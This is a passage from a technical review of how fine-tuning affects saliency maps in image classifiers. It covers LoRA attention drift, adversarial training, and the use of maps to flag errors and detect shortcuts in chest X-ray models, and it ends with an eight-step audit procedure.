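Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this reduces the number of trainable weights from 589,824 to 12,288. The available experiments measured attention rather than saliency maps, so they don't show whether training fewer weights keeps the maps closer to those of the checkpoint, as one might expect.

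*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA in 80 runs, using the same four learning rates and five seeds for both methods. Xia measured the change in the entropy of the attention weights, where a positive change means that attention spread over more patches.

On satellite photographs, full fine-tuning raised attention entropy by 1.8% at the smallest step size, spreading attention slightly, and lowered it by 4.0% at the largest, concentrating attention. LoRA raised entropy slightly at every step size. On pet photographs, full fine-tuning lowered entropy by 1.6% to 3.6%, and LoRA lowered it by at most 0.8%. A comparison at a single step size could therefore give a misleading picture of either method.

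However, LoRA and full fine-tuning do not learn equally well at the same step size. At the smallest step size, LoRA reached only 19% accuracy on the pets, so little change in its attention would be expected. The results at the largest step size are more informative because LoRA reached 91.9% accuracy, slightly more than the best result for full fine-tuning. Its attention still changed less than with full fine-tuning.

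A follow-up found that the direction of the change depends mostly on the task. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) suggests that attention spreads when the evidence is a texture covering the whole image and concentrates when it is a single object. This explanation predicted that attention would spread on a new texture dataset and concentrate on a new traffic-sign dataset. In the later blocks, attention spread in seven of the eight texture configurations and none of the eight traffic-sign configurations. Nearly all of the overall change occurred in these blocks, which matches the finding that early layers change least in convolutional networks.

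Fine-tuning methods can change attention by similar amounts but features by very different amounts. On the satellite photographs, the selected full fine-tuning and LoRA configurations increased attention entropy almost equally (0.99% and 0.98%). But on CIFAR-100, which neither had trained on, the fully fine-tuned networks kept 41% of CLIP's original accuracy, while the LoRA networks kept 86%. Feature similarity to the checkpoint, measured with CKA, was a much more reliable guide than attention to which runs lost more of this accuracy.

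Attention also differs from attribution, because a patch can receive most of the attention and contribute nothing to the class score. Suppose a block gives two patches weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and their information would contribute 0 and 5 to the score before weighting. The total contribution is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, all of it from the patch with little attention. Xia therefore treats attention as a description of the network's structure, not an explanation of its predictions. Neither paper compares saliency maps, so neither shows that LoRA keeps those maps closer to the checkpoint's or makes them more repeatable.

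### Captions or labels

An intermediate training stage can affect the maps even when the final stage is identical. In *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, Kibria and Lafond trained two versions of a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, one to name bird species and the other to help a language model write captions. They then fine-tuned both versions to name the species, using the same settings.

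The maps come from attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers, and from a variant that also uses gradients of the class score. The variant is closer to attribution because it accounts for the predicted class. In the variant's maps, 68.5% of the weight was on the background for the model trained only on labels, compared with 61.4% for the model trained on captions first. The model trained on captions first was slightly less accurate, at 84.7% compared with 85.7%.

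The captions described the birds without mentioning the background, which might explain this. But the background share also fell, from 52.8% to 47.9%, on pet photographs whose captions described the surrounding scene as well. With a larger transformer on the birds, the gradient-based maps improved by a similar amount, while the plain rollout maps hardly changed.

Kibria and Lafond also covered the image step by step, starting with the areas the map ranked highest. The caption-trained networks lost confidence faster, which Kibria and Lafond interpret as a closer match between the maps and what the networks use. However, these networks also lost confidence faster when the lowest-ranked areas were covered first, so they may just tolerate missing patches less well.

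The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of captions. The label-only version trained on species labels in both stages, while the caption version trained on them only in the second, so less training on labels could also have reduced the weight on the background. A third version that skipped the first stage would help separate the two explanations. The experiment also had no scratch-trained comparison, because training from scratch on so few images gave much lower accuracy and did not converge reliably.

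### Training for steadier maps

Some researchers try to make maps steadier by changing the training itself. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, start from a network with a single unit, $f(x) = H(w^\top x)$, whose input gradient is $H'(w^\top x)\,w$. For two similar images $x$ and $x'$, the gradient maps differ by at most

$$\max|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\;\lVert x'-x\rVert$$

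The maps are steady when the slope of the output changes slowly. This relationship doesn't apply directly to ReLU networks, because the slope of the ReLU function jumps at zero, but it suggests that smoother networks should have steadier maps.

Adversarial training is one way to make a network less sensitive. Before each update, the training program searches for the small change to the pixels that increases the error most, then trains the network on the altered image. Bhusal and colleagues combined adversarial training with a block that blurs the feature maps near the start of the network, passes the result through a learned mixing step, and adds it to the original maps.

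When noise was added to the test images without changing the predictions, adversarial training kept the input-gradient maps more similar, and the blurring block made them more similar still. The maps also concentrated on fewer pixels. But adversarial training worsened another measure of stability, the change in a map divided by the change in the class scores, where lower is better. On ImageNette it rose from 2.74 to 2.88, and blurring lowered it to 2.77. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 2.33 to 2.55, and blurring made almost no difference.

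These experiments test sensitivity to the input. They do not compare maps between seeds or include class activation maps, and the ImageNette network was trained from scratch, so it is unknown whether the method would make fine-tuned runs agree more. Adversarial fine-tuning might also change the pretrained features more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

Adversarial training lowered accuracy from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. With blurring added, accuracy was 80.8% and 66.6%, respectively. The ImageNette attacks changed each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, so the large drop on that dataset may partly reflect the training settings. Finding the pixel changes also took 20 to 40 extra passes through the network for every update.

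People may not notice this loss when they look at the maps. Bhusal and colleagues showed 65 graduate students maps for clothing pictures and CIFAR-10 photographs without telling them which network had produced each map. On a five-point scale, the students' trust in the classification averaged 2.0 for the ordinary networks and 3.1 for the adversarially trained networks with blurring, even though the adversarially trained networks were about ten percentage points less accurate.

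## What can an auditor conclude from the saliency maps of a transferred model?

The saliency maps of a transferred model can lead an auditor to suspect, for example, that it relies on a label in the corner of an X-ray. The auditor can then test this by changing the image. The maps are weaker evidence about a disease, because fine-tuning the model again may produce different maps. They are also of little use for detecting wrong predictions. In a test with more than 300,000 decisions per model, they added almost no information about errors beyond the model's confidence.

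### Three uses of a saliency map

An auditor explaining one trained model works with fixed weights. The map of that model isn't wrong just because another fine-tuning run might have produced a different one. The greater risks are that two saliency methods give different maps for the same prediction, or that a tiny change to the image changes the map. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten saliency methods on medical images after reducing the contrast, compressing the files or adding speckle noise, as can happen in ordinary use. The maps were often unstable. Some methods kept the bright area in the same place, while others better preserved individual pixel values.

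An explanation of this kind applies only to one set of weights, so the auditor needs new maps whenever the developer retrains the model.

Variation between runs is a bigger problem for researchers who want to learn about the data or a disease. If one fine-tuned network highlights the edge of a tumour and the next highlights its centre, researchers cannot conclude from either map that the edge distinguishes malignant tumours. Averaging over runs helps, but runs that start from the same checkpoint may agree only because of what they inherited from it.

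Doctors might also use maps to catch individual errors, for example by distrusting a pneumonia prediction when the map highlights the shoulder. This works only if wrong predictions tend to have less plausible maps than right ones, and still do after the model moves to another hospital. Repeatable maps do not guarantee this, because every run could produce equally plausible maps for right and wrong predictions.

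### Maps as an error alarm at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether saliency maps can flag a model's errors. They fine-tuned two ImageNet-pretrained models, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested the models on other X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital, and two hospitals in Hanoi. Each pairing of an X-ray with a disease counts as one decision, which gives 303,768 decisions per model. About 86% of these involve NIH X-rays, so the conclusions about new hospitals are based on the other 41,760.

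The maps located findings less accurately than radiologists did. On 520 annotated findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct region for 57.5% of findings with the DenseNet-121 and 38.1% with the transformer. Radiologists who marked the most representative point hit the region 88.8% of the time. The DenseNet-121's hit rate ranged from 96% for an enlarged heart at the NIH to 5% for thickening of the lung's lining in Hanoi, but hit rates do not correct for size, and a heart is a much larger target.

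To test whether maps can reveal errors, Chapagai and colleagues gave each map a plausibility score. This is the share of the map's weight that lies in the chest region, divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A map with its weight spread evenly scores 1. They compared this score with the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting the disease.

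The table shows the results for diseases that the DenseNet-121 reported. AUC here measures how well correct reports can be told apart from wrong ones, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Site | Reports that were wrong | AUC of map plausibility | AUC of confidence | Change in AUC from adding plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 64% | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
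| Hanoi | 57% | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

The last column refers to an error detector that Chapagai and colleagues calibrated at the NIH. It combined confidence with a check of whether the prediction changed when they mirrored the X-ray. For both models at every site, the confidence intervals ruled out a gain of more than 0.011 from adding plausibility. The same limit applied to diseases that the models had missed.

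In Hanoi, keeping only the more confident half of the DenseNet-121's reports lowered the share of wrong ones from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the most plausible maps lowered it only to 50%. At the NIH, choosing by plausibility left a slightly higher share of wrong reports than keeping them all.

### Why the alarm reversed between hospitals

At the NIH, the DenseNet-121's reports with more plausible maps were wrong slightly more often than other reports made with similar confidence. In Hanoi, reports with more plausible maps were right more often. An error detector calibrated at the NIH therefore wrongly treated a plausible map as a sign of error in Hanoi, and detected errors less well than without the maps. LIME and SHAP maps shifted in the same direction, so the cause was not specific to Grad-CAM.

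Chapagai and colleagues think that much of the reversal comes from the mix of diseases at each site. Suppose, for example, that a model makes 100 reports each of two diseases, and its maps always get a plausibility score of 2 for disease A and 1 for disease B. At one hospital, 30% of the reports of A and 50% of the reports of B are correct, so the AUC for separating correct from incorrect reports by plausibility is 0.40. At another, 60% and 30% are correct, and the AUC is 0.65. Higher plausibility would appear to indicate an incorrect report at the first hospital and a correct one at the second, even though all maps for the same disease have the same score and so can't separate correct reports from incorrect ones within that disease.

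Within single diseases, the median AUC of plausibility was 0.51 at the NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi, which fits this explanation. The labels also differed in quality. Software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports, so some predictions counted as wrong there were probably correct, whereas five radiologists had agreed on the labels in Hanoi.

Recalibrating the detector with labelled cases from each site did not produce a clear gain for reported diseases, but it raised the AUC for missed ones by up to 0.052. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a hospital should instead use its labelled cases to adjust the thresholds and confidence scores. At Stanford, the DenseNet-121 ranked X-rays well for fluid in the lung tissue (AUC 0.83) but detected less than 1% of cases, compared with 42% at the NIH, a problem that an auditor can find without a saliency map.

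### What the score identity means for errors

In the DenseNet-121, the class score is the average of the class activation map plus a constant, so an auditor cannot use the map as an independent check on the score. A confident false positive has a high score, so its map must contain high values for the disease somewhere, as the map of a true positive does.

The only new information in the map is where the evidence lies. Although the plausibility score for reported diseases was almost unrelated to confidence, it added no useful information, because the evidence for false reports also lay mostly in the chest. The identity does not apply to the vision transformer, whose maps were no more useful.

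The plausibility score is lenient because a map that highlights the wrong lung can score as well as one that highlights the correct one. A finer measure might detect more errors. Chapagai and colleagues also trained each model only once. Their confidence intervals cover variation between patients, so we don't know whether a second fine-tuning would show the same reversal. They had no scratch-trained models, and no doctors looked at the maps.

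### Shortcuts that maps helped to find

Saliency maps have a better record when auditors look for a fault in the model as a whole. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained DenseNet-121 to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. As in several earlier studies, the positive and negative images came from different sources, so the model could use any systematic difference between the sources to predict the label. The model did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on images from elsewhere.

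The saliency maps came from Expected Gradients, a variant of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs. Many also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, as well as arrows, image edges and the position of the shoulders.

DeGrave and colleagues then tested these suspicions. They swapped the side markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative image and compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size. In the negative image, the new marker raised the predicted log odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. Judging by the published p-value, only four of the random patches raised the odds more. Moving the shoulders to the top of another negative image also raised the predicted odds sharply.

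These tests cover a few selected images, but they show that the markers affected the output, which the maps alone could not establish. Pretraining was probably not the cause, because a simpler network that DeGrave and colleagues trained from random weights had the same difficulty with images from elsewhere.

External testing can miss a shortcut that works at both the training hospital and the test hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so a COVID-19 model could use either and still pass an external test. They therefore regard explanation methods as a prerequisite for clinical use.

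Without an intervention, the evidence is much weaker. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* reports that Grad-CAM and gradient maps of an Xception network highlighted the lower lungs and the outline of the heart. The finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, tubes and written annotations, which the paper describes only as possible shortcuts. This caution is justified, because sick patients have more tubes, and a tube being highlighted on the map does not show how much the prediction depends on it.

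An auditor who looks at one map at a time can easily overlook a shortcut that appears in few images. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes a way of summarising maps by the objects or regions in each image that detected shortcuts present in only a small fraction of images. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups maps with similar patterns and then tests whether acting on the highlighted regions changes the model's performance.

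Achara and colleagues' method can also detect shortcuts that people cannot see. In one experiment, they trained a classifier to detect fluid around the lungs, using chest X-rays in which 99.5% of the patients with fluid were women and 99.5% of those without it were men. They compared the image regions it relied on with those used by a classifier for sex, after removing what both had in common with a classifier trained on balanced data. The remaining correlation was about 0.9 for a ResNet-50 and moved towards zero as they balanced the training data.

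Comparing with the balanced classifier should also remove much of what all three classifiers share because of their ImageNet checkpoint. But the auditor must already suspect that sex matters and have the data to train two more classifiers.

### Shortcuts that maps missed

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. They planted known shortcuts by adding a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They then drew saliency maps with input gradients, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

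When the tag was in the image, the maps usually marked it, but they often did so even for clean networks, which did not use the tag. On the dog photographs, the SSIM between the input-gradient maps and a map that marked only the tag was 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for clean networks. An auditor who saw the tag marked in a map could not have told whether the network relied on it.

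Adebayo and colleagues also looked at images without the tag, as an auditor who didn't know about it would. For three of the four methods, the maps of shortcut and clean networks differed, with an SSIM of only 0.32 to 0.42. But two clean networks with different seeds can also have quite different maps, so such a difference does not indicate a shortcut. Variation between runs therefore makes it harder to explain even a single model.

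They then asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 to 5. With SmoothGrad maps, the median answer for a shortcut network was 3, whether or not participants had received a warning about possible shortcuts. Without an explanation, it was 4. The maps made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the network. The only group that rejected it had received a warning and an explanation based on named concepts instead of a heatmap.

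Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. They criticised SSIM because heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 on one SSIM-based measure, nearly as high as ideal heatmaps. In their own test, they trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones for each type of shortcut, all with different initial weights. They then trained a separate classifier to distinguish the two groups by their heatmaps and tested it on networks it had not seen.

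For simple pictures of shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise. Guessing would give 50%. It was often right even on images without the shortcut, if they belonged to the class the shortcut marked. Because the test networks had new initial weights, the classifier must have found differences larger than the ordinary variation between runs. But an auditor could use this method only after training many networks with the same shortcut, so they would need to know the shortcut beforehand.

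In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in an ImageNet network by fine-tuning it for two more epochs on data in which about one image in 3,000 had a small patch and a false label. A smiley-face patch, for instance, made the network classify images as "bullfrog". They tested 16 saliency methods on images containing these patches, and most struggled to highlight them better than an edge detector did. The fine-tuning makes this test especially relevant to transferred models.

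Casper and colleagues scored each map by its correlation with the whole area of the patch. This may be too strict, since a map that marks only the smiley's mouth would score poorly but could still alert a person. Their broader objection, which applies however the maps are scored, is that maps cannot reveal a trigger that is missing from the auditor's images, and an auditor who has images with the trigger could also find the fault from the predictions. They had more success with methods that generate new images to provoke a particular answer.

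In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch and mistook many sheep without the patch for cows. Grad-CAM could not explain these errors because the patch was absent from the misclassified images. Methods that trace a prediction back to the training images did reveal the patch.

Saliency maps can occasionally reveal a shortcut even when it is missing from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a small test in which a white square in the corner marked pictures of cars. On images without the square, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map still fell in that corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for input gradients. This may have happened because the square's position was fixed, so the network could learn to respond to that corner whether or not the square was there. An auditor would also need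 to know how often a clean network's maps peak in the same corner.

Both sets of studies therefore support using maps to investigate something visible that the auditor can then test, but they do not support treating normal-looking maps as evidence that a model has no shortcut.

### Separating the model from the cases

A saliency map can highlight the wrong place because of the model, the saliency method or the image. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to separate these causes. Jaheen trained three kinds of network, starting from ImageNet weights, to tell malignant from benign lesions in mammograms, and tested whether their maps were worse for dense breasts, where tissue looks white and can hide a tumour.

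The brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell on or very near the cancer in 44% of images of dense breasts and 58% of the others. A random point would have hit the cancer slightly more often in dense breasts than in the others, so chance does not explain the gap. Part of the gap arose because dense breasts more often contained clusters of tiny calcium specks, which the maps located poorly in general. Adjusting for such differences reduced the gap from about 14 hits per 100 cancers to 8, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

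Jaheen used three controls to test whether the models contributed to the unadjusted gaps. The first was a filter that marks bright spots without using a network. It also did worse in dense breasts, but by less than the maps did. The second was a set of networks with random weights, whose maps showed no gap.

The third control tested how much each model relied on the lesion. Let $z(x)$ be the model's score for the image, $x_0$ the same image with the lesion filled in from the surrounding tissue, and $x_1, \dots, x_m$ versions with a region of the same shape filled in elsewhere. The reliance on the lesion is

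$$R = \big[z(x)-z(x_0)\big] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[z(x)-z(x_j)\big]$$

If filling in the lesion lowers the score by 1.2 and filling in other regions lowers it by 0.3 on average, the reliance is 0.9. Jaheen found lower reliance in dense breasts. So some of the poor maps seem to have correctly shown that the model relied less on the lesion.

Jaheen also repeated the Grad-CAM analysis with two more training seeds. The measure was how much more weight per pixel a map placed on the lesion than on the rest of the breast, in bits (one bit is a factor of two). The adjusted gap between dense and other breasts was −0.15 bits in the main analysis. The gap's standard deviation across seeds was 0.19 bits, as large as across architectures. A researcher with a single fine-tuned model could easily have found no gap, or one twice as large.

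### What regulators and guidelines ask for

Guidance on medical AI recommends explainability in general terms. Chapagai and colleagues cite FUTURE-AI, a 2025 international consensus guideline that lists explainability among its six guiding principles. According to Elangovan and Ting, 2025 guidance from the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, requires explainability in proportion to clinical risk. "Requires" may be too strong, because FDA guidance normally contains recommendations that do not bind manufacturers.

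Elangovan and Ting also say that this guidance has no framework for cases where saliency methods disagree. Two approved devices could make identical predictions but show doctors contradictory heatmaps. Elangovan and Ting want manufacturers to state in their submissions which saliency method they used.

They cite FDA research from 2025 that emphasises consistency, meaning that an explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly. Testing for this does not detect variation between fine-tunings. Following a reporting checklist does not necessarily detect it either. Chapagai and colleagues followed CLAIM, a checklist for AI studies in medical imaging, but trained each model only once. A heatmap in a submission therefore does not by itself show that anyone has compared it with the maps of another run or tested it for shortcuts.

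### An audit procedure

The first steps below need only the trained model. The later steps also need the training data and enough computing power to train more models.

1. Decide what the maps are supposed to show, and measure the model's ordinary performance at the new site first. The failure to detect fluid in the lung tissue at Stanford was visible in the error rates, and the remedy was a new threshold.

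2. Draw maps with at least two methods that work differently, such as Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method. Elangovan and Ting found that the choice of method can change which network looks most stable, and the monitor wires in the COVID-19 study stood out only in the finer maps. Leave out any method whose maps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

3. Compare the maps with baselines. For localisation, these should include the hit rate of a random point, a filter that uses no network and a network with random weights, as in Jaheen's study. For a fine-tuned model, add the map of a new head trained on the frozen checkpoint.

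4. Look for patterns across many images, including images from every class and from other sources. The sheep experiment shows why this matters. Check whether a clean model's maps mark the same feature, because Adebayo and colleagues found many false alarms.

5. Change the image to test what the maps suggest. Remove the suspicious feature, or add it to images that lack it, and make equally large changes elsewhere for comparison, as DeGrave and colleagues did. Adebayo and colleagues counted how many clean images switched to the suspected class when they added the feature. They classed a network as relying on the shortcut if more than 85% switched, and as clean if fewer than 10% did. If the output does not change, the map may have been a false alarm, but the model may also have a second cue that is enough by itself. Removing both cues together would show this.

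6. Fine-tune the model again with several seeds if the conclusion is about a disease, a group of patients or a training method. With Jaheen's standard deviation of 0.19 bits between seeds, the average of three runs has a standard error of 0.11 and the average of ten has one of 0.06. An auditor who cannot retrain the model should limit the conclusions to the model in use.

7. Repeat the fine-tuning from several checkpoints, since runs from one checkpoint may share an inherited shortcut, and train some models from random weights if possible. If the scratch-trained models also rely on the feature, changing the checkpoint is unlikely to remove the shortcut.

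8. Before anyone uses the maps to catch individual errors, test them on labelled cases from the hospital in question, separately for each disease. They should detect errors that the model's confidence does not. In the study by Chapagai and colleagues, they failed this test for reported diseases at every site, so confidence is the better starting point for monitoring.
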